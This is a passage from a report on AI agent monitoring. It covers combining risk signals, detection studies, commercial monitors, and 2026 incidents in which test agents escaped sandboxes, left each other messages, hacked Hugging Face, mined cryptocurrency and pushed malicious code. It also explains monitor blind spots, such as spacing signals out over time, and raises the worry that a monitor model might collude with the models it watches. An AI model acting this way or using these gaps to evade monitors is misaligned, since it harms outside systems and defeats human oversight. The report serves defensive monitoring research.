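Evidence about an agent often arrives over several hours or several runs, so the monitor has to decide how long to remember it. A common choice is exponential decay:

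R(t) = R₀ × 2^(−t/h)

where h is the half-life. With a half-life of six hours, run A's noisy-OR score of 0.79 falls to about 0.40 after six hours and 0.20 after twelve. When a new signal arrives, the monitor combines it with whatever remains of the old score.

Timing then affects the score. If run A's three signals arrive six hours apart instead of together, the score after the last one is 0.62. A monitor with a threshold of 0.7 would not raise an alert, though it would have if the signals had arrived together.

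A longer half-life catches slower attacks, but it also lets more harmless signals accumulate. Suppose an agent sets off a harmless signal of 0.3 every six hours. Its score never exceeds 0.46 with a six-hour half-life, but it climbs to 0.73 and crosses the threshold with a 24-hour half-life.

Canale measured this effect by lengthening the half-life from 1 to 24 hours. False alerts rose from 9.7 to 120 a day, and the share of attacks found within the budget of ten fell from 56% to 33%. He recommends a separate detector for slow attacks. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) over several days is one candidate.

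### Counting one cause twice

In run A, the agent may have been uncertain about the amount because it hadn't opened the refund policy. The signals of 0.4 and 0.5 would then have a single cause, but noisy-OR treats them as separate evidence. One remedy is to group related signals and apply noisy-OR to only the largest in each group. This lowers the score from 0.79 to 1 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65, below the threshold of 0.7.

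Double counting can distort probabilities even more. Suppose 0.1% of runs are bad and each of two signals is ten times as common in bad runs as in good ones. Seeing one signal raises the chance that a run is bad to about 1%. Seeing both raises it to about 9% if the signals are independent, but if the second always accompanies the first, the chance is still about 1%.

An example in *KYA* shows how easily this happens. A bank's loan agent tries to export applicants' personal data with a tool outside its permitted list. That one attempt sets off three signals, for a refused tool call, a policy violation and an out-of-scope tool. The system's runtime score is

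min(50, Σ wₖ log₂(1 + cₖ))

where cₖ is the number of signals of kind k in the past 24 hours and wₖ is the weight of that kind. The logarithm is there to make variety count for more than repetition. As a result, if the three kinds have equal weights, this single attempt scores as much as seven attempts that each set off only one kind of signal, because 3 × log₂ 2 = log₂ 8.

Canale's monitor normally raises an alert when two rules agree and the score is high enough. As a partial remedy, he tested requiring agreement between independent detectors instead of between rules. This cut false alerts from 290 to 78 a day, while the share of attacks found fell only from 62% to 58%.

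### Published scores and the evidence for their weights

The simplest published score is a weighted sum for laboratory robots. Yang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LabGuard*, calculate

R = 0.25 × speed + 0.25 × proximity + 0.30 × chemical hazard + 0.20 × uncertainty

The paper describes the weights as fixed heuristics. With these weights, the greatest possible chemical hazard scores 0.30 if nothing else is wrong, which is lower than the 0.40 produced by four mild signals of 0.4 each.

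The researchers tested the score in a simulated laboratory, on a pouring task designed to provoke unsafe behaviour. Without any safety system, the robot completed the task in 10% of trials. Adding the risk score alone left this at 10%, adding only a filter on the robot's movements raised it to 30%, and the full system reached 40%. These results are weak evidence about the weights, because the score mostly logs dangerous moments for later analysis. The full system's protection comes mainly from rules and limits that can block or change an action.

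Satta Chiris and Mishra (2025), in *AURA*, adjust the weights to the context of each action. Their score runs from 0 to 100:

γ = 100 × Σ_d u_d (Σ_c p_(c|d) s_(c,d)) / Σ_d u_d

Here d is a type of risk, such as privacy or irreversibility, and u_d is its importance. A language model gives that risk a score s_(c,d) in each context c, and people correct the score if needed. The weight of the context is p_(c|d). For privacy, an unknown website might have a weight of 0.8 and a score of 0.9, while the time of day has a weight of 0.2 and a score of 0.1. The privacy score is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

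This is still an average, so it can hide one extreme risk. Under the sample thresholds, the system automatically approves any action scoring below 30. With four equally weighted types of risk, run B would score 25 and pass. The suggested weights have a similar effect. They give 50% to universal risks, 40% to field-specific risks and 10% to action-specific risks, so a danger specific to one action can add at most 10 points.

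Satta Chiris and Mishra also measure how unevenly the risk is spread. Their concentration coefficient, which is 200 times the weighted standard deviation of the scores, is 87 for run B and 37 for run A. They advise a targeted review when the average is low and the spread is high. But their sample thresholds use only the average, so an operator would have to add a check on the spread. In their example, an agent signs up for websites. One sign-up scores 58, so the agent stops and asks the user to confirm an email address. They don't measure whether the scores predict harm.

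*KYA* uses a different rule for each part of its static score, which rates an agent's set-up before it runs. For data, it counts only the most sensitive type, because reading internal memos adds no risk if an agent already has health records. It adds up the scores for powers such as running code and using a command shell, since each enables new kinds of damage. It then multiplies the total for dangerous combinations. For example, it multiplies the score by 1.5 if an agent runs code and accepts input from users, which in one case raises the score from 63 ("high") to 94 ("critical"). The combined multiplier is capped at 2 and the score at 100.

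The multipliers changed the risk category of two out of six example agents, but this doesn't show that the new categories are more accurate. Because the total is capped, an agent whose set-up already scores 100 gets the same total however badly it behaves. The weights also don't always produce the intended order. The runtime score is supposed to treat one out-of-scope tool call plus one data leak as worse than ten out-of-scope calls. Ten calls score about 3.5 times as much as one (log₂ 11), so this is true only if a leak has at least about 2.5 times the weight of an out-of-scope call.

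The default weights in *KYA* come from governance literature, simulated attacks and expert judgement, and were not calibrated on real incidents. In tests, the system blocked or flagged 89% of 1,200 attack prompts. This result measures the checks that produce the signals, but provides little evidence about the weights that combine them.

### Eleven pipelines and ten false alerts a day

Canale's study, published in November 2026, is the most thorough comparison of rules for combining signals. It covered people, devices and services, not language-model agents, so its figures don't carry over directly. The problem is similar, though, because one attack leaves weak traces in several logs.

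He modelled the network on Google's published descriptions of its infrastructure. It has 200 people, 343 devices and 23 services, which produce about 415,000 events a day in 35 kinds of log. He added 26 types of attack and harmless activity that resembles them, such as emergency repairs and nightly backups. Eleven families of detection pipelines processed the same events in ten simulated worlds. Each world lasted 36 hours, with the first 12 reserved for learning.

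The main measure is recall within the review budget, which is the share of attacks found by going through the alerts from highest score to lowest until false alerts exceed ten a day. The table compares this recall with each pipeline's results at its own threshold.

| Pipeline | Recall at own threshold | False alerts a day | Recall within ten false alerts a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed signatures of known attacks | 73% | 4,640 | 0% |
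| Isolation forest | 36% | 270 | 3% |
| Behaviour baselines | 56% | 317 | 7% |
| Sum of signals | 61% | 399 | 2% |
| Plain noisy-OR | 62% | 290 | 10% |
| Maximum | 16% | 0.9 | 16% |
| Noisy-OR weighted by rarity | 62% | 30 | 49% |
| Tuned rules without fusion | 60% | 62 | 52% |
| Tuned noisy-OR weighted by rarity | 63% | 11 | 63% |
| Tuned graph fusion | 71% | 19 | 71% |

Signatures found the most attacks at their own threshold, but they also produced 4,640 false alerts a day, too many for anyone to read. Plain noisy-OR found nearly four times as many attacks overall as taking the maximum, but it did worse within the budget because frequent harmless signals pushed too many good entities to the top of its list.

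Weighting by rarity largely fixes this. It divides each signal s by an amount that depends on f, the number of times its rule fires per day:

w = s / (1 + f/10)

If the uncertainty signal in run A fires 40 times a day, its value falls from 0.5 to 0.1, which lowers the score from 0.79 to 0.62 when the other two signals are unchanged. In the experiment, this one change cut false alerts from 290 to 30 a day without lowering recall.

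Tuning adds exceptions for individual people, devices and services. If a rule fires on an administrator's ordinary work during the learning period, the system ignores that rule for that administrator. Tuned rules alone reached 52%, so a fair estimate is that fusion adds 11 to 19 percentage points. Comparing fusion with untuned signatures would exaggerate the benefit.

Graph fusion also passes risk between linked entities. For example, a signal on a laptop adds 40% of its weight to the owner's risk score, but risk does not spread through anything with more than 150 links. When Canale removed only the links, recall fell from 81% to 62% for attacks whose traces crossed several layers of the system, but only from 66% to 63% for attacks within one layer. *KYA* applies a related idea to agents by lowering an agent's trust score when another agent working for it misbehaves.

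A learned combination did better than the untuned rules. Canale trained a stacking model, a classifier that uses other detectors' outputs as features, on three labelled worlds. On seven new worlds, it found 59% of the attacks within the budget, compared with 45% for noisy-OR weighted by rarity and 37% for a naive Bayes model, which treats the signals as independent.

These figures use the test labels to set each threshold at the point where false alerts reach ten a day. When Canale set the thresholds on three worlds and applied them to the other seven, the recall of the tuned fusion pipelines stayed within a point. But each pipeline exceeded ten false alerts a day in two to four of the seven worlds, so an operator with a limit of ten should aim for fewer when setting thresholds.

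The combined scores rank alerts better than they estimate probabilities. Canale checked this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, where lower is better. Noisy-OR weighted by rarity scored 0.24, hardly better than the 0.25 from always stating 50%, while tuned graph fusion scored 0.10.

### Larger fleets and new attacks

When Canale multiplied the people and traffic by ten, recall within the budget fell from 62% to 32%. These figures are for a pipeline that sends severe rule violations straight to analysts and fuses the other signals, not for tuned graph fusion. Some loss is unavoidable because, with ten times as much harmless activity, the false-positive rate must be ten times lower to stay within the same budget.

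Detection fell further on new attack types. Canale wrote ten of the 26 types after tuning the rules. At its own threshold, tuned graph fusion found 97% of the older types and 30% of the new ones. Tuned rules without fusion found 85% and 22%. Fusion kept a small advantage on the new types but still missed most of them.

Part of the loss came from missing signals. Three of the new types involved copying unusual amounts of data, and no detector measured those amounts in the relevant logs. After Canale added baselines for each user, table and hour of the day, the system found 29 of 39 such attacks without extra false alerts. But he designed these baselines after seeing the gap, so this result doesn't show how well the system would detect the next new attack.

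He also tested a language model as a final check on the alerts. When the model reviewed every alert from the rarity-weighted pipeline, it removed about 90% of the false ones, but it also removed so many true alerts that 31% to 44% of the detected attacks never reached analysts. The recommended pipeline overrides the model for alerts with a risk score of at least 0.9 and for rare severe signals, so these always go to analysts.

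Over three worlds, this pipeline found 61% of the attacks with 5.8 false alerts a day, and the model's decisions caused none of the misses. On three new worlds it found 57%, and the model's decisions caused four misses. The overrides only partly explain why the model caused so few. It often dismissed true alerts here too, but graph fusion usually raised several alerts for each attack, so at least one tended to remain. The extra alerts also made more work for analysts, who opened about 4.3 case files for every attack detected.

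### When combining signals helps

Combining signals should help most when they are individually weak, carry different information and concern the same agent or run. Suppose three signals each have an AUROC of 0.76 and follow bell curves with the same spread in good and bad runs. If their errors are independent, the average of the three has an AUROC of 0.89. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average reaches only 0.78. Averaging one of the signals with pure noise lowers its AUROC to 0.69, so adding a poor signal can make the risk score worse.

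Canale's results fit this pattern. In one test, each attack consisted of three faint anomalies on the same person or service, a few hours apart. Noisy-OR weighted by rarity detected 70% of these attacks, compared with 25% for signatures, which are applied to each event separately. It also produced far fewer false alerts.

In another test, employees' computers installed 300 harmless new programs a day. The signal for a never-seen program then fired so often that rarity weighting gave it almost no weight, and recall on malicious programs fell from 70% to 5%. Adding a malware classifier's score raised recall to 93% because the classifier examines the program itself, which gave it evidence that the other signals lacked.

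Combining signals worked less well on other datasets. On a synthetic insider-threat dataset, with a limit of ten false alerts a day, behaviour baselines alone detected 53% of cases, compared with 47% for graph fusion and 30% for noisy-OR weighted by rarity. On real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, the fusion pipelines at first detected none of the attackers' activity. The records came from a single type of log, so there was little to corroborate a suspicious login.

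Adding a graph neural network, which estimates how likely each new connection is, produced one correct alert on the Los Alamos records, covering 19 of the 169 cases. But on the simulated network, the same type of signal lowered recall within the budget from 52% to 33%. Canale therefore recommends judging a signal by how much it improves the whole pipeline at the same budget rather than by how well it performs alone.

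Studies of language-model agents also suggest that combining signals and tuning their weights may bring only modest gains. Naagarajan and Streif found that equal weights did nearly as well as tuned ones, and Li and colleagues found that combining five uncertainty measures did not help halfway through a run. A team with few labelled failures could reasonably start with equal weights or the maximum score, add overrides for severe violations, and adopt a more complex rule only if that rule finds more bad runs for the same number of false alerts.

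## What have monitors of deployed agents found?

Canale could calculate recall because he had planted every attack. A company that monitors deployed agents knows only which runs its monitor flagged and which problems were found by other means. Its reports are therefore poor evidence of recall, but they can show how many alerts real traffic produces and which signal first reveals a serious incident.

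### OpenAI's internal coding agents

OpenAI's staff use coding agents that can reach some of the company's internal systems, including its safeguards' code. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, describes a monitor for these agents, separate from the one OpenAI runs on its customers' agents. The language model GPT-5.4 Thinking reads each conversation, including the agent's reasoning, tool calls and their results, within 30 minutes of its end. It assigns a category and a severity level, and people investigate the suspicious cases.

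The monitor covered more than 99.9% of this coding traffic and processed tens of millions of trajectories over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them caused by OpenAI's own tests. No real conversation reached the highest level, which is reserved for rare and serious behaviour such as coherent scheming.

That is about seven moderate alerts a day, which a small team can read. If there were 20 million trajectories and all 1,000 alerts were false, the false-positive rate would still be only 0.005%. The random forest that did best in the earlier comparison of detectors had a rate of 0.5%, which would produce 100,000 false alerts on the same traffic. The comparison is loose because the 1,000 excludes any alerts of lower severity. A benchmark with a few hundred good runs is too small to measure a rate this low.

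Most of the problems involved agents trying too hard to finish the task. In one case, an agent that was refused access tried several ways around the restriction before it settled on an approach that complied. OpenAI found that its own instructions to the agent had encouraged this. It reworded them, which made such incidents rarer but did not end them.

### Why these figures do not give recall

Recall depends on how many bad runs the monitor missed, which nobody knows. If 500 of the 1,000 alerts were real problems, recall would be 91% with 50 missed problems and 10% with 4,500. OpenAI would have published the same figures in both cases. According to Tarre, the company acknowledges that it can't yet confidently measure the miss rate on open-ended traffic.

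Reading a random sample of unflagged runs would help show how many bad runs the monitor missed, but bad runs are so rare that the sample has to be huge. If reviewers read 3,000 unflagged runs out of 20 million and found nothing wrong, up to 0.1% of the rest, or about 20,000 runs, could still be bad at the 95% confidence level. To show that the monitor had missed fewer than 500, they would have to read about 120,000 runs without finding a bad one.

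OpenAI also says the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, and found more that they hadn't. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of reports, which Tarre does not give. If the reports were a random sample of all bad runs, catching 59 out of 59 would put recall above 95% with 95% confidence, but catching 10 out of 10 would only put it above 74%. The reports are probably not a random sample, because employees report what they notice, and misbehaviour that is obvious to them is likely to be obvious to the monitor too.

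The monitor also caught every case in a test where an agent tried to sabotage code changes. OpenAI notes that this test is easier than real deployments in several respects. Testers can measure true recall with planted attacks, but only for the kinds of attack they thought of.

A later version of the system includes a step that could supply part of the missing number. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes the system's layers: activation probes, which are small classifiers that read the model's internal activations; a model that reviews the run; an agent that investigates; and an automated investigation before people respond. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that the probes are set to catch as much as possible, even if that causes some false alarms, and that a random 5% of the activity they don't flag still goes to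 the reviewing model.

Each bad run found in that 5% represents about 20 that the probes missed. If the probes had caught 300 real problems and the sample turned up 5 more, the best estimate would be 100 missed and a recall of 75%. With only 5 cases, though, the true recall could be from about 56% to 90%. The estimate also covers only the probes, and a bad run that the reviewer also misses counts as good. Internal coding traffic bypasses the probes and goes to the reviewer, so the sample gives no information about the agents in the March report.

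### Using a model to monitor its own kind

Some readers of the March report objected that monitoring exists to guard against models nobody fully trusts, yet the monitor was one of OpenAI's latest models. If such a model ever started to scheme, it might not report a copy of itself.

One of the monitor's developers agreed that collusion is a concern and that OpenAI needs to measure it. He argued that the most capable models are the best monitors for now, because the misbehaviour seen so far comes mostly from an obsession with completing the task or appearing to complete it. He added that several different monitors, including older models, read every trajectory.

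The second part of this reply is stronger than the first, because the evidence that agents are over-eager rather than scheming comes largely from the monitors themselves and can't rule out scheming that they would hide. Older models used as monitors are less prone to this problem, though models from one company share much of their training and may share blind spots. A network log is more independent than either, since no language model selects its contents.

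### Two commercial products

Google's Agent Anomaly Detection, which was in private preview in September 2026, resembles the two-stage screening described earlier. According to Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview*, a first layer of statistical and small machine-learning models picks out unusual sessions. A language model then judges those sessions and explains its verdict, and a third layer examines individual tool calls. All three layers run asynchronously, so they can't stop an action.

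*Google's new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an inventory agent to show 100 items at a time. The agent calls its listing tool repeatedly, starting further down the list each time, until it has retrieved the entire catalogue. No call fails or breaks an explicit rule, but the pattern is unusual.

With 50,000 products, that would be 500 calls. A loop detector that looks for identical calls with identical results would find nothing, because every call returns new items. The number of calls would stand out, but it can't distinguish a competitor copying the catalogue from a buyer checking stock. The language model can at least compare the calls with the user's request, but a competitor and a buyer could type the same request.

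Google's product also covers loops, retries that swing back and forth, excessive token or bandwidth use, privilege abuse, and agents that abandon their assigned role. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Introduces Unique AI Agent Identities in New Gemini Enterprise Platform* reports that the product looks for anomalies in behaviour, while a separate Google service covers known malicious activity, such as connections to addresses with a bad record. The customer has to build the agent with Google's kit, run it on Google's platform and log the full text of prompts and responses, which for the refund shop would include the hospital letter.

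Microsoft's Entra ID Protection monitors the accounts that agents use to sign in to other systems. Microsoft documents six detections for agents. Two compare an agent with its usual behaviour, flagging access to resources it doesn't normally use and more sign-ins than usual. A third flags failed attempts to reach resources the agent has no permission for. The other three flag an agent that signs in on behalf of a user already marked as risky, activity that matches known attack patterns, and an agent that an administrator has confirmed as compromised.

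Entra could detect the refund agent signing in to the payroll system for the first time, but not a $400 refund for a $40 kettle, because the agent would sign in to the payment service as usual.

| Signal | Google | Microsoft Entra |
|---|---|---|
| Anomaly score | Unusual sessions | Unfamiliar resources |
| Policy violation | Departures from role, instructions or guardrails | Attempts to reach unauthorised resources |
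| Uncertainty | Not listed | Not listed |
| Deviation from a baseline | Trends in logs and traces | Each agent's normal activity |
| Resource spike | Tokens, computing, bandwidth | Sign-ins |
| Repeated failures | Loops and retries | Failed access |
| Exposure to a regulated domain | Not listed | Not listed |
| Published recall or false-positive rate | None | None |

The missing accuracy figures matter more for Entra because its output can block an agent. Microsoft's *Enable ID Protection and Deploy Risk-Based Conditional Access for Agents* explains that the detections feed a risk level of low, medium or high, and a policy managed by Microsoft automatically blocks agents at the high level. Legitimate agents could also be blocked, although the guide states that they are unaffected. For example, a refund agent would sign in unusually often after its shop recalled a faulty kettle. The guide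 sensibly advises administrators to run a new policy in report-only mode and check the sign-in logs before they enforce it.

All six detections are currently offline, meaning Microsoft computes them after the sign-in. An agent can therefore do harm between a suspicious sign-in and the block.

Customers can produce some of the missing figures. In Entra, an administrator who has investigated an alert can confirm a compromise, mark a false positive as safe, or dismiss an alert that was correct but harmless. After a few hundred alerts, the company can use those labels to calculate the precision for its own agents. Google plans to let customers test their own detection rules on past traffic, which would show how many alerts a rule produces. Neither feature identifies bad runs that triggered no alert.

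### How the 2026 incidents came to light

In the Hugging Face incident described earlier, at least one other warning came before the outage in early July. The dates in OpenAI's technical report show that there were several correct signals and that the response was slow.

| Date | Signal or event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | An internal team sees agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission | Those later in charge of the response do not learn how significant this is |
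| 27 June | A security tool detects scanning inside the research network | Responders trace it to a cybersecurity test, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | An alert follows the failure of an overloaded internal service | Responders find a compromise, take the service offline and rebuild it. Tests resume on 7 July |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again | None |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems | None. Hugging Face discloses an intrusion on 16 July |
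| 19 July | A security tool detects unusual identity-related calls | Responders begin to stop the tests about five and a half hours later |

The decisive alert came 11 days after the agents regained internet access and eight days after they first compromised Hugging Face. It was partly luck, because the alert would not have occurred if the agents had left OpenAI's own infrastructure alone that day. The activity that triggered it had played no part in the Hugging Face intrusion, and responders connected the two only on 20 July.

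The agents' reasoning was the most informative signal that OpenAI missed. The company already had monitors that read reasoning, but they had focused on internal coding rather than research workloads such as this test. The 99.9% coverage reported in March could therefore be accurate and still exclude the agents that caused the year's most serious incident.

Operators could also have used a simpler signal, by paying closer attention to long runs on tasks that kept failing. This would not have required reading any of the agents' reasoning. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the total but 93% of the tasks discussed on the agents' message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as a solved one to appear there. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to take part in the board. However, this pattern was found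 in hindsight, and most agents that struggle with a hard task may only waste tokens.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a similar case at the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government. On 28 July, general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The team found that an agent had proposed malicious code to a public software project. They ended all runs within an hour of the alert, but the unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July.

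AISI traced the network alert to one run. Automated scanning and manual review of all 122 runs then found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them. The transcripts contained much more evidence than the network alert had revealed, but AISI had no monitor built to read them during the test. A maintainer of the software project, who was outside AISI, had also noticed something wrong and refused the malicious code. As at OpenAI, some tasks appeared impossible to the agents, here because of mistakes in the instructions, though AISI adds that some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed.

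An earlier case involved ROME, a model that researchers were training to act as an agent on Alibaba's cloud. *Let It Flow* (2025) reports that the first warnings came from a managed firewall, which flagged attempts to reach internal resources and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team initially suspected a configuration error or an outside attacker. The alerts kept returning at irregular intervals, so the researchers compared the firewall's timestamps with the training records and found that the traffic coincided with particular episodes in which the agent ran code.

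The agent's log of tool calls had recorded the behaviour all along. The mining also diverted graphics processors from training, so comparing computing use with the assigned work might have revealed it. *Let It Flow* does not state how long the behaviour went on before the first alert.

In all three cases, ordinary security tools outside the agent detected the problem, and the agent's own records then showed the cause. This supports the earlier argument for monitoring the network and operating system as well as the agent's log. It doesn't show that network signals have better recall than the agents' records, because nobody was reading those records live. The sample is also biased toward incidents that produce unusual network traffic. An agent that caused harm through permitted tools, such as the refund agent paying the wrong customers, would produce no such traffic, so an operator who relied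 on it would miss the incident and never report it.

### Tests on past incidents

OpenAI has since extended its monitors to all internal traffic from its coding agent, Codex, and to every reinforcement-learning run and evaluation with models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. In a simulation of the July incident, the new system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face.

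That result is encouraging, but the developers built the system after studying the incident, so it is weaker evidence that the system would catch a new one. An alert in a replay also doesn't guarantee that staff would act on it. In June, the on-call staff had a correct alert and let the test continue.

A new incident in September is a better test. A model found a way to reach the live internet from an environment meant to be isolated. OpenAI's monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. One success can't establish a recall rate, and any incident the monitors missed would go uncounted unless someone found it another way.

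The results may also change with the next model. Pachocki (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, reports two indirect measures: how well a model can solve problems without writing out its reasoning, and how much it can control the reasoning it does write. They suggest that more capable models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning. OpenAI is now extending this kind of monitoring to more of its agents.

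### What companies leave out

Deployment reports can reveal failures that a benchmark would count as successes. The security tool's alert of 27 June was correct, so it would have earned full marks on a benchmark. Only the record of what people did next shows that the alert prevented nothing. Real incidents also include behaviour that no test designer had thought to plant, such as separate agents leaving each other messages.

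But the company that runs the monitor usually decides what to publish, and its choice of denominator can change how complete the coverage looks. An employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined OpenAI's monitoring from the inside for three weeks. Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026) reports METR's estimate that the system, as it stood on or before 21 July, covered roughly 75% to 94% of internal agent traffic. This is consistent with the 99.9% figure from March, which refers to coding agents in standard set-ups, but a reader who saw only the March figure could easily conclude that almost all agent activity was monitored.

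The exercise described in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) also examined whether agents could in principle disable or subvert the monitoring. The full findings are in a 61-page report given to OpenAI's staff, and a summary is public. OpenAI has told METR that it fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but METR hasn't verified this.

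Developers have good reasons to withhold some details. A description of what a monitor misses would help attackers and could end up in the training data of the models it monitors. The developer who answered questions about the March report thought openness was worth the risk because it might make monitoring normal across the industry.

The lack of published incidents from other companies is therefore hard to interpret, since they may have well-behaved agents, weak monitors or legal departments that are cautious about disclosure. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta both disclosed, in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, that their models had hacked real systems during testing. Comparing published counts would penalise the companies that monitor most thoroughly, because better monitors find more incidents.

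Companies could make their reports much more useful, without describing any weakness, by publishing a few more numbers for each type of agent: how many runs took place, how many the monitor read, how many alerts people confirmed, how many planted attacks were tried and how many the monitor caught, and how many bad runs turned up in a random sample of unflagged ones. OpenAI's March figures include the approximate number of runs and alerts, but not how many of the 1,000 alerts were tests or how many of the rest were correct, so outsiders can't calculate precision, and they can't calculate recall either.
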